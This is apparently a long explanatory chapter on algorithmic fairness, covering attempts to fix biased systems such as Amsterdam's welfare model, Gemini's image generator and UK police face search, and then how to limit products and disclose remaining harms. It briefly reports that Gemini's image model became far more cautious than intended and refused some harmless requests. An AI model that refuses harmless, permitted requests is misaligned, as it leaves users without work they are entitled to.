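The manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The result was experimental, and they were still working towards a version for general use when the paper came out.

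Relying on doctors to correct the scores achieved much less. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each score band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

### Amsterdam's reweighted model

Amsterdam tried to fix the fault in Smart Check, its model for picking out welfare applications that deserved investigation, by adjusting the data. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city gave Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* several versions of the algorithm, with data on how it had judged real applicants. Their investigation came out in 2025. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the analysis.

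Smart Check scored each application on 15 characteristics, which did not include gender, nationality or ethnic background. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. Being wrongly flagged could therefore be distressing even for someone who kept their benefits. The city decided to compare the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged.

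The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts check the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city's caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants apparently less often than Dutch ones.

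The city then reweighted the past cases it had used for training. It gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less among cases that investigators had labelled as worth investigating, and did the opposite among the other cases. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data, and the retrained model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. In its entry for the pilot in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city listed its bias analysis as an advantage of the new approach.

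From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all new applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The city had wanted fewer investigations, but the model mostly led to more. Applications it flagged were barely more likely to deserve investigation than those caseworkers had picked. In late November, the city announced that it would shelve the project.

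The training data explains some of these results. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. A model that learns from such cases will tend to flag too many people, and a higher threshold could have corrected that. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed gap harder to explain. The new weights may have corrected an imbalance that existed among people caseworkers had already chosen to investigate, but not among ordinary applicants. The evidence is also limited, because the pilot lasted only three months and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

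### Why fairness measures conflict

Whether Smart Check was biased, and against whom, depended partly on the measure. These are the figures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

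Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the measures, but flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants. This happened because the two groups had different base rates, meaning the share of people who truly belong in the "yes" category. The figures imply that investigators judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones to be worth investigating.

Some of these measures cannot all be equal across groups when base rates differ. For example, a model might be used on two invented groups of 1,000 people, with base rates close to Amsterdam's. In each group, it finds half of the true cases, and a third of its flags are wrong.

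| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 600 | 480 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 240 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 120 |
| People with nothing to find | 400 | 520 |
| False positive rate | 150/400 = 37.5% | 120/520 = 23.1% |

The model treats the groups alike on two measures, yet an innocent person in the first group is far more likely to face an investigation. A short formula explains why. If $p$ is the base rate, $t$ is the share of true cases the model finds and $w$ is the share of flags that are wrong, then

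$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{w}{1-w} \times t$$

When $t$ and $w$ are the same for both groups but $p$ is not, the false positive rates must differ. To bring the first group's rate down to 23.1%, the model could make only about 92 wrong flags in that group. If a third of its flags were still wrong, it would find 184 true cases instead of 300. If it still found 300, only 23% of its flags would be wrong, so a flag would mean something different in each group.

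A perfect model would avoid this conflict because it would make no wrong flags. But it would still flag 60% of one group and 48% of the other, so it would fail any test that required it to flag equal shares of both groups.

A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the problem when it compares it to whack-a-mole, in which reducing one gap always widens another. But no model can close every gap while base rates differ, so the team has to decide which error matters most for its product. Obermeyer and colleagues studied a programme for sick people, so they tested whether patients with equal scores were equally ill. Amsterdam looked at wrongful flags because an investigation can harm the person flagged.

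### Levelling down

A team can also close a gap without helping anyone. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have a cancer, and a screening program finds 90 of them in group A and 70 in group B. The team could make the rates equal by raising the threshold for group A until the program finds only 70 there. The program would then miss 20 more people in group A and still find only 70 in group B.

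This change could look like an improvement in overall accuracy. If the higher threshold also spares 300 healthy people in group A a false alarm, the program makes 280 fewer mistakes in total, so software that searches for the most accurate model with equal detection rates may choose that threshold. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that this is a common result of defining fairness only as equality between groups. Standard methods tend to combine improvements for the worse-off group with losses for the better-off one, including unnecessary losses.

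They make four arguments against levelling down. First, it harms people needlessly where good performance is valuable in itself, as in medicine. Second, it fails to show equal concern for the people affected, weakens solidarity between groups and can add to stigma. Third, it falls short of the purpose of equality law, which is to improve the position of disadvantaged people. Fourth, it conflicts with many theories of justice, including ones that value equality alongside other things.

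Their alternative is to set a minimum rate for every group. If the program must find at least 85 of the 100 cancers in each group, the team lowers the threshold for group B and leaves group A at 90. Fifteen more people in group B get a diagnosis, but the group also gets more false alarms. A gap of 5 points remains, but both groups get good service.

A loss for the better-off group isn't levelling down when it is necessary for somebody else's gain. For example, the hospital programme could take only so many patients, so a better target would give some healthier white patients' places to sicker Black patients.

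Equal rates can also be justified when the data are biased, because one group may do better only in the records. Suppose people in two districts make mistakes on their benefit forms equally often, but inspectors check one district twice as thoroughly and find twice as many. A model trained on the inspectors' records will flag more people in that district. Forcing it to flag the same share of people in each district will lower its measured accuracy, but that accuracy is measured against the same biased records.

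Amsterdam's labels may have been biased. The city admitted that they were open to subjective interpretation, and Lighthouse Reports warned that caseworkers might have wrongly labelled non-Dutch people as suspicious more often. If so, part of the difference between 60% and 47% came from prejudice, and equal flagging would have been more accurate. The city could have checked by asking new investigators to judge a sample of cases without seeing the applicants' nationality. If the difference had remained, equal flagging would have meant investigating more innocent Dutch applicants or overlooking real errors by non-Dutch applicants.

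Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down might occasionally be justified, but found that developers seldom do the measurement and analysis needed to justify it.

### Gemini's images of people

Google's attempt to make its image generator's output more diverse failed because it applied one correction to requests that needed different treatment. In February 2024 the company let its Gemini app generate pictures of people. *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025) recounts that users soon found the app drew Black Vikings and Asian Nazis without being asked to. On 22 February, three weeks after launch, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that Google had paused the feature and that critics including Elon Musk were calling the company "woke".

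*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) gives Google's explanation of what went wrong. Google wanted a request for football players, for example, to produce a range of people, but its tuning didn't account for requests that clearly should not produce a range, such as those set in a particular historical period. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

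Google began to bring the feature back on 28 August 2024 (Axios, *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people*, 2024). It used a newer model, Imagen 3, and started with paying users in English. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions technical improvements, better evaluation sets and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

Later audits of Google's models found the opposite fault. Balestrio (*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, 2026) asked Gemini Flash 2.5 Image for 1,600 pictures with neutral requests such as "a person". Software classified 95.9% of the people as white and none as Black or Asian. For OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, the share classified as white was 96.9%. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, 2026) used requests that named an occupation, a place or a surname,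 and compared three models' pictures with US census data. Google's Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented white people more than the other two models did.

Both audits relied on software to classify race, and neither shows whether Google's response to the 2024 complaints caused the new pattern. But a team that tested only for historically inaccurate diversity would have missed the new pattern.

*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for both faults. It has 60 requests, 20 of which leave gender and race open, such as "farmer", while the rest determine one of them, such as "pope". Precision is the share of the groups a model draws that fit the request, and recall is the share of the groups fitting the request that the model draws. For gender, a model that draws both male and female popes has a precision of one half, while one that draws only male farmers has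 perfect precision but a recall of one half.

Most of the models the researchers tested had high precision and low recall. They then tried several fixes on one of them, Stable Diffusion 3.5. Adding gender and race at random increased diversity but also changed people whose gender or race the request had specified. The fix that worked best had a language model decide which traits the request left open and rewrite the request accordingly. The test used only 60 requests, and software judged the pictures, so it is better for comparing fixes than for approving a product.

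*Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* derives a mathematical trade-off between factual accuracy and diversity, with an upper limit on how well a model can do on both. A model below that limit can still improve on both, which is consistent with the gains from rewriting requests.

### Instructions and internal edits

Instructions are the easiest fix to apply to a language model because they require no retraining. In their hiring experiments, Karvonen and Marks tried four, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. The instructions became unreliable once the tests included realistic details. Adding a description of Meta as the employer raised the racial gap in one open model's interview rates from 2% to 11%, averaged over the four instructions.

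Small changes to the request had unpredictable effects. Three commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9% when they could answer only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first, then returned when the researchers added that only the top 10% of candidates should pass. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

The researchers then edited the models' internal representations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and a trait such as gender often corresponds to a particular direction in them. To find it, the researchers ran each model on artificial texts about different groups, averaged the numbers for each group and took the difference, with some rescaling. As the model read a résumé, they moved its numbers to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

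$$v' = v - (\langle v, u \rangle - b)\,u$$

Here $v$ is the original list of numbers, $u$ is the direction, $\langle v, u \rangle$ is the position of $v$ along it, and $b$ is the midpoint. If texts about men average 5 along the direction and texts about women average 1, the midpoint is 3. A résumé at 4.6 and another at 1.2 both move to 3, and their positions along every perpendicular direction stay the same.

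The edit usually cut the gap to below 1% and always to below 2.5%. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in an alumni group from a historically Black college, even though the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

This is promising evidence for internal edits, but it covers only four open models, two racial groups and two genders, and the tests mostly lacked detailed job descriptions. Karvonen and Marks also cite an earlier internal edit that removed about half the bias and worked poorly when the wording of the request changed. A company that rents a commercial model usually can't edit its internals. An edit that stops a hiring tool from using gender would be a bad idea in a medical tool that has to use a patient's sex.

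### Signs that a fix has failed

Suppose the makers of the speech-to-text tool add recordings of accent B to its training data and retrain it. Their release criteria are a word error rate of at most 12% and a gap of at most 3 points. The invented results below include a third accent, C.

| Test | Accent A | Accent B | Accent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix, original test | 8% | 16% | 10% |
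| After the fix, original test | 8% | 11% | 13% |
| After the fix, new speakers in the same conditions | 8% | 14% | 13% |
| After the fix, live meetings | 9% | 15% | 14% |

Accent C has gone from passing to failing, but a team that looked only at accents A and B in the original test would conclude that the fix had worked. Similarly, Amsterdam corrected only for nationality. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap. The team should therefore retest every group after a fix, including those that had no problem before.

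Accent B's improvement is also smaller than it looks. Its error rate is 3 points higher with new speakers than in the original test, perhaps because the team had repeatedly adjusted the tool until it did well on the test recordings. Testing with speakers whose recordings weren't used to develop the fix gives a more reliable result. In live meetings, the error rates for accents A and B both rise by another point, so background noise or interruptions are a more likely cause of that rise than accent.

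Testing a model on live data after a fix can reveal that a bias has reversed, as well as whether the original bias has returned. Amsterdam had tested its first model on real applications without letting the results affect anyone. Doing the same with the reweighted model might have exposed the new gaps before they affected applicants.

A later update can also undo a fix. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations from four generations of Stable Diffusion. The widely used SDXL favoured men more than the older SD 1.5 and the newer SD 3 Medium did. A team that replaces the model inside its product therefore has to repeat the fairness tests, even if the new model is better in other ways.

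## Limiting the product

When a fix fails or would take longer than the team has, a company can limit the product instead. Every limit takes something away from some people, often people the product served well.

### Six kinds of limit

| Limit | Example | Who is protected | Who loses a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a feature | A photo service stops guessing people's emotions | People whose faces it misreads | Users who found the guesses helpful |
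| Bar a use or a class of customer | A transcription company forbids customers to score interviews with its tool | Job candidates | Employers, and candidates who would have had a quicker answer |
| Require approval | Customers describe their use before they get access | People affected by uses the company would refuse | Small customers without the time or contacts to apply |
| Raise the confidence needed | A face search returns only very close matches | People who resemble a suspect | Victims whose attacker the search no longer finds |
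| Abstain in doubtful cases | A clinic tool leaves a blank when it is unsure of a drug name | Patients who might take the wrong drug | Doctors who have to fill in the blanks |
| Add human review | A recruiter checks every rejection | Candidates the system wrongly rejects | Employers who pay for the checks, and candidates who wait longer |

Bans and approval schemes depend on enforcement. A company that runs the product on its own servers can cut off a customer who breaks the terms. If customers install the software themselves, the company may never learn that one of them has broken the terms.

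Raising the confidence threshold and abstaining both make a system act less often, but users see different things. An officer whose face search finds no match above a raised threshold gets an empty list, just as they would if the person were not in the database. When a system abstains by leaving a blank in a clinic note, the doctor can see that something is missing.

Abstaining can still disadvantage the group it is supposed to protect. Suppose the hypothetical speech-to-text tool holds back an interview from scoring when it has low confidence in its transcript, and that this happens to 40 of the employer's 800 applicants with accent A and 60 of the 200 with accent B. That spares 60 people with accent B a score based on garbled words. But if the recruiter listens to the unscored interviews only after offering most of the jobs, applicants with accent B are six times as likely to be considered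 late (30% against 5%). The employer can avoid this by making no offers until someone has assessed everybody. The team should also check the 140 transcripts from accent B that the tool did pass on, because a transcript can be wrong even when the tool's confidence is high.

### Removing a feature: Twitter and Google Photos

Twitter removed its automatic cropping after measuring the bias that later became the subject of its public competition. Its researchers put pictures of two people side by side and recorded which one the software favoured. In May 2021 the company reported that the software departed from equal treatment by 8% in favour of women over men, 4% in favour of white over Black people, and 7% in favour of white over Black women. Twitter had already begun showing photos with standard proportions in full on its phone apps. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the ethics team, concluded that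 people were better placed than an algorithm to decide how to crop a picture.

Few users lost anything they valued, and people posting photos gained control over how their photos appeared. A feature that offers so little benefit is a good candidate for removal even when the measured gap is small. The company, now called X, dismissed most of Chowdhury's team in November 2022, so it lost the people best placed to notice if a similar fault returned.

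Google limited its Photos app by removing only a few labels. In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that the app had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label. *Wired* tested the app in 2018 with tens of thousands of animal pictures and found that it still did not label gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys. The *New York Times* got a similar result in 2023. Google told the newspaper that the benefit of the labels did not outweigh the risk of harm.

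That is a reasonable judgement about the label. Someone who can't search their holiday photos for gorillas loses very little, while another mistake of the same kind would be deeply insulting. But the block doesn't fix the underlying recognition software, and it makes the software harder to check from outside, because users can't tell whether Google has repaired the fault or only hidden it. If the same software also confused Black users with one another when it grouped photos by person, blocking the word "gorilla" would not help them.

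### Barring customers and uses: Microsoft

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in April 2019 that the company had refused to sell face recognition to a California police force, which wanted to use car and body cameras to scan the face of everyone officers stopped. Smith said the software had learned mostly from pictures of white men, so its errors would have led officers to hold more innocent women and people from ethnic minorities for questioning. Microsoft did supply the technology to an American prison because it judged that the setting was limited enough and that the software would improve safety there.

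In June 2020 Microsoft extended the refusal to every US police department until the country had a national law, grounded in human rights, on the technology. In 2024 it repeated the ban in the terms for Azure OpenAI, the service through which it sells OpenAI's models. The limit has lasted for years because ending it depends on Congress. It binds only Microsoft, so police departments can still buy from other companies.

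In 2022, Microsoft restricted face recognition to approved uses, retired the emotion feature, and ended general access to its software's guesses about gender, age, hair and make-up. Existing customers had a year to apply for approval or lose the recognition service. Microsoft made an exception for Seeing AI, its app that describes the surroundings to blind people, who may have no other way to get the information about a stranger's face that sighted users can see for themselves. Such exceptions avoid harming people who depend on a feature, but the descriptions are no more accurate for them than for anyone else.

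### Police face searches in the UK

In 2024, UK police chiefs limited a biased face-search system, then lifted the limit the following month. Officers use the system to identify an unknown person in a picture, such as a still from a security camera. Software from Cognitec compares the picture with about 19 million photographs of people in custody, held in the Police National Database. It scores each photograph for similarity and returns those that score above a threshold.

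The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, to test facial recognition software. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the results. The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 photographs, mostly from real custody records. It counted how often the software found the volunteer in 3,513 searches where the volunteer was in the database. It also ran 3,914 searches where the volunteer was not in the database, so any match was false.

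| Threshold | People in the database found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

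At a threshold of 0.80, nearly 10% of searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned somebody else. The rate for Black men was 0.4%.

A false match harms a lookalike in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the security-camera picture. The two people are usually, but not always, from the same demographic group.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches but created a different disparity. The software then found 98% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people. Police would therefore fail more often to identify a suspect or missing person who was Black.

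On these figures, 0.85 looks like a good compromise. Compared with 0.80, it lowers the true match rate by 1.6 percentage points and removes more than 90% of the false matches. The laboratory found the remaining differences too small to be statistically significant. But the test pictures were generally clear, whereas many real ones come from poor security footage. The real database is also about 100 times as large, which makes a false match more likely. Police would need to repeat the test under their own conditions before choosing a threshold.

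### Why police chiefs lifted the limit

The laboratory shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024, according to *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026). Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to internal police documents cited in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey). The documents show that the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold, which significantly reduced the bias. The share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision in October.

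The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) gives a rate of 25,000 searches a month. At that rate, the change would have cut searches with a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500 a month. The council acknowledges the reduction in bias in its documents but describes a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Some forces complained that a once effective tactic now produced results of limited use.

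Police defend the lower threshold on the grounds that a higher one could leave more crimes unsolved. The council's lead for the database told DESIblitz that the decision was "not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public from dangerous people. The council had also reissued its training and guidance. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both check a possible match before anyone acts on it. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

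Critics reply that a wrong lead can harm someone who is never arrested, and nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of one. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and that false matches also waste police time. According to the Morning Star, the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee forces, concluded that police had used the technology "without adequate safeguards".

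The disagreement depends on how many of the lost leads were correct, which neither side has published. After the change, 42 of every 100 searches stopped returning a possible match. If 35 of those had pointed only to the wrong people, the higher threshold was mostly sparing innocent people and saving officers' time, but if 35 had included the right person, it was leaving offenders unidentified. The laboratory's results can't settle this, because a blurred picture of the right person may score below a threshold that a clear one would pass. The council could have taken a few hundred leads from before the change, picked out those that scored below the new threshold, and checked how many of them investigators had confirmed. It could also have kept the higher threshold for routine cases and allowed the lower one, with extra checks, for murders and kidnappings.

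Without that evidence, the police argument shows that the limit hindered officers, but not that it was a mistake. The lower threshold disadvantaged people in the database, who had no say. Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, the month of the reversal. The country's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), did not hear of it until late November 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called this disappointing, given its regular dealings with the Home Office and the police.

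The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold police now use. But the Home Office says that, at the police setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 and below, where the gaps between groups were large.

### The replacement and the findings of November 2026

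The Home Office chose to replace the algorithm, but updating the old one might have helped sooner. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that police were using version 5.5 when version 5.9 was available, and that Cognitec says its updates greatly reduced bias. The company has an interest in that claim, but the police could have tested it.

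The replacement comes from another company, Idemia. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to test it in operational conditions early in 2026 and expected it to enter service that year. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, says that forces can begin to adopt it in 2027. That is more than two years after police chiefs learned of the bias.

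The November announcement calls the new algorithm "without bias". The Home Office had earlier said, more carefully, that police can use it at settings where tests found no significant variation between groups. The old algorithm also had no false matches at a high enough threshold. A force that lowers the threshold to get more leads could bring the bias back, so the new software needs a rule about which settings police can use, as well as a good test result.

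In the same announcement, the government promised a new law, independent testing for bias and a watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a police force using the technology. William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, supported the plan. But in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks who will judge whether each use of the technology works and is acceptable, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. A watchdog that sees only average results could miss a threshold change like the one in October 2024.

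The police inspectorate, which examined these searches at the government's request, also reported in November. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face-comparison software, summarises the inspectorate's findings. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. The figure was 56% before the threshold rose in 2024, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same searches. The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Forces had also kept custody photographs they should have deleted, so some people risked a false match only because their picture was still there.

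Essex Police set a stricter limit on a different system, live face recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera. The force paused its use after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

Gikay (2026), a legal academic who responded to the government's consultation, objects to bans and moratoria because they stop police from gathering the evidence needed for good safeguards. This objection is fair for problems that appear only in real investigations, such as officers trusting the software too much. It applies less to the search algorithm's bias, because the laboratory measured that with volunteers and stored photographs, without making anyone a suspect.

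### Whether human review catches the errors

After the police lowered the threshold again, they relied on human review to protect people from false matches. Review can reduce the total harm without reducing the inequality. Suppose police make 10,000 searches for white women and 10,000 for Black women, none of whom are in the database. At the laboratory's rates for a threshold of 0.80, about 10 searches for white women and 990 for Black women return a false match. If officers reject nine in ten false matches in both groups, 1 remains for white women and 99 for Black women. Far fewer people are at risk, but the ratio is the same. To leave only 1 for Black women, officers would have to reject 99.9% of that group's false matches. That would be difficult, because the software has already picked out the faces that look most alike.

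Reviewers may also adopt the system's bias. In 2025 Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington published an experiment in which 528 people chose between job candidates of different races, with résumés of similar quality, for 16 occupations. Some worked alone, and others saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers controlled how strongly these recommendations favoured one race.

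People who worked alone or with unbiased recommendations chose candidates of each race at about the same rate. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. Some did so even when they thought poorly of the AI's advice. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status first made participants up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against stereotypes.

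The experiment probably overstates how often a recruiter would follow bad advice. The candidates were equally good, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse one, whereas a recruiter might resist a recommendation to reject someone who was clearly better. The participants also had no stake in the result. But many real decisions are between similar candidates, and in those cases a biased recommendation can decide who gets an interview. The study gives a team good reason not to count human review as a safeguard until it has tested the reviewers.

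The police inspectorate's report is more recent and concerns trained people doing their own jobs. It found that in some cases officers relied too heavily on possible matches without making enough other checks. Forces also failed to record some searches, so nobody could later check why a person had become a suspect. The report shows that officers did not always follow the rules the police chiefs described, though it does not contradict that description. A similar safeguard, doctors' judgement, barely raised the share of Black patients who enrolled in the hospital programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

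A reviewer can correct an error only if the material they review reveals it. In the interview tool, a recruiter who reads the transcript of a candidate with accent B will find a muddled answer and may agree with the low score. To catch the error, the recruiter has to listen to the recording. Of the 1,000 applicants, 530 failed, and if each interview lasts 20 minutes, listening to all 530 takes about 177 hours. An employer that bought the tool to save time may decide to have recruiters read the transcripts instead.

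Reviewers also do better if they form their own opinion before seeing the system's score, which could sway them. The team can measure reviewers' accuracy by slipping in cases with known answers. If reviewers see 100 false matches for each group and accept 5 in one and 20 in the other, review is widening the gap. The team should also record how often reviewers overrule the system. A rate close to zero may mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is really checking, and the team can tell which only from the cases with known answers.

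### How limits go wrong

Some limits become permanent because the people they disadvantage don't complain. Google had little reason to restore the gorilla label, since a working label would win few customers and a mistake would revive the scandal. By contrast, its pause on Gemini's pictures of people lasted about six months. A permanent limit can be justified, but someone should make that decision. Each limit therefore needs a review date and a stated condition for ending it, such as a test result for the worst-off group.

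Some limits exclude the people they were meant to protect. Suppose the makers of the speech-to-text tool stop it from captioning speakers with accent B because it misquotes them. The misquotations end, but a deaf colleague now gets no captions when those speakers talk, and colleagues may invite the speakers to fewer meetings. The average word error rate across the remaining captions would fall, so the product would appear to have improved. A team should therefore count the people a limit shuts out and include them in its results. If those people depend on the service, the company can offer a substitute, such as a human captioner.

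Pressure to lift a limit tends to build quickly, because its drawbacks are easy to see. Every officer who got an empty list in September 2024 knew about it, while people whom the higher threshold had saved from a false match had no way of knowing they should defend it. Officials were also encouraging forces to search more. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025) reports that the inspectorate told forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to compare available images with the databases before closing an investigation. The inspectorate criticised the forces' checks the following year.

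A team can prepare for this by deciding in advance what evidence would justify lifting the limit, and by giving the decision to someone who is not responsible for the product's sales or results. It should start counting the harm avoided on the day the limit takes effect. In the police case, that would have meant recording, for each group, how many wrong people the old threshold would have returned but the new one did not.

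## Disclosing a known harm

A product may still work worse for some groups after its maker fixes or limits it, and the maker then has to decide whom to tell and what to tell them. The people who read the disclosure are often not the people the fault harms.

### Forms of disclosure and who reads them

Model cards and system cards are public documents in which a developer describes what a model, or a product built on it, can do, how the developer tested it and where it fails. Developers write them mainly for buyers, engineers, researchers and regulators. Microsoft's Transparency Notes serve a similar purpose for its platform services. In its 2022 Standard, Microsoft aims this documentation at people who decide whether to use a system for a task and people who build it into other products. The documentation must cover limitations, uses that need extra care, and how far the test results apply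 to uses the company hasn't tested. The team reviews it every year, and whenever the system's uses, functions or evidence of accuracy change.

Microsoft introduced new templates for application and platform cards in 2026 and has published 20 of these cards since January. It says they cover behaviour, capabilities, limitations, safety components and governance, but doesn't mention results for separate groups. The cards also list what customers should do, which Microsoft calls "shared responsibility".

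A warning in the interface reaches users while they can still do something about an error. Captioning software, for example, could underline words it transcribed with low confidence. Putting a warning beside the name of anyone with a particular accent would be worse, because it would single them out in front of colleagues.

Job candidates and patients seldom see the cards or the interface. They need a notice that a system will help judge them, and they need it early enough to ask for an alternative.

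In a public audit, someone outside the product team tests the product and publishes the results. Some auditors work for the company they audit, while others test products without asking the company. Journalists, lawyers and competitors read the results, so an audit can put pressure on a company even if no customer sees it.

### What Microsoft's Standard requires

The Standard has a separate disclosure requirement for each of its three fairness goals.

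| Requirement | Groups | Remaining gaps | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1.9, quality of service | Any that may fall below the minimum performance | Any that may exceed the maximum | Factors that account for the low performance and the gaps |
| F2.9, allocation | Those between which a difference remains | All of them | Factors that account for the differences |
| F3.7, stereotyping, demeaning and erasure | Those at risk | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

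Under F1.9, a team that set its maximum gap at 10 points would not have to publish a gap of 8, whereas F2.9 has no such threshold. None of the three requirements explicitly includes reporting a number. A statement that a product is "less accurate for accent B" might therefore satisfy F1.9, even if the product gets half the words wrong.

Microsoft gives background noise and image resolution as examples of factors that can explain a gap. Such an explanation is useful if the customer can act on it, perhaps by buying better microphones, but it can also become an excuse. If most speakers with accent B work in a noisy call centre, noise may explain the gap, but those speakers still get worse captions.

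All three requirements are about what customers are told. A separate goal, T1, covers people who are subject to decisions that a system informs. The team must design the system so that these people can understand its intended uses and interpret its behaviour, and must test whether they can. T1 doesn't require the team to tell them that the system works worse for their group, so an employer could learn that it works worse for some accents while its job candidates never find out.

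Many current releases contain much less than F1.9 requires. Desai and colleagues found that cards commonly give accuracy on the BBQ benchmark as their only bias figure. Such a card doesn't show which group is served badly, how large any gap is or why it exists. F1.9 binds only Microsoft, but buyers could ask any supplier for the same information.

### Writing a useful warning

The disclosure "May be less accurate for some speakers" is true of almost any speech-to-text tool, so it gives a buyer no reason to choose differently. It is also too vague for any test to prove it wrong.

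The makers of the hypothetical speech-to-text tool can write something better, using the live-meeting results they got after adding recordings of accent B. A notice for companies that buy the captions might read as follows (the details are invented):

> In live meetings, this tool gets about 15 words in every 100 wrong for speakers with accent B and 14 for accent C, compared with 9 for accent A. The tests did not include phone calls. Employers should not use the captions to appraise or discipline employees, and should provide a human captioner for anyone who relies on captions to follow a meeting.

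The notice names the groups, the size of the gap, the test conditions, the uses to avoid and a remedy. A company with many accent B speakers can see that the problem concerns it and check the figures on its own recordings. The notice also covers the groups and gaps in F1.9, because both accents exceed the tool's 12% limit and both gaps exceed its 3-point limit.

F1.9 also calls for an explanation of why accent B's error rate is 6 points higher than accent A's. The makers should say that they don't know the cause. Noise and interruptions don't explain the gap, though they seem the obvious cause, because live meetings added only one point to each accent's error rate.

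A candidate whose interview the tool will transcribe needs a different notice. It should explain that software will transcribe and score the interview, that the software makes more mistakes with accent B, and that the candidate can ask for a person to listen to the recording instead. It should say how to ask and state that asking won't count against them. Without the option of a human listener, the notice would mostly worry the candidate.

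### New York City's published bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is a large real-world test of disclosure. Since July 2023, it has required audits of hiring tools and made employers notify candidates. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties.

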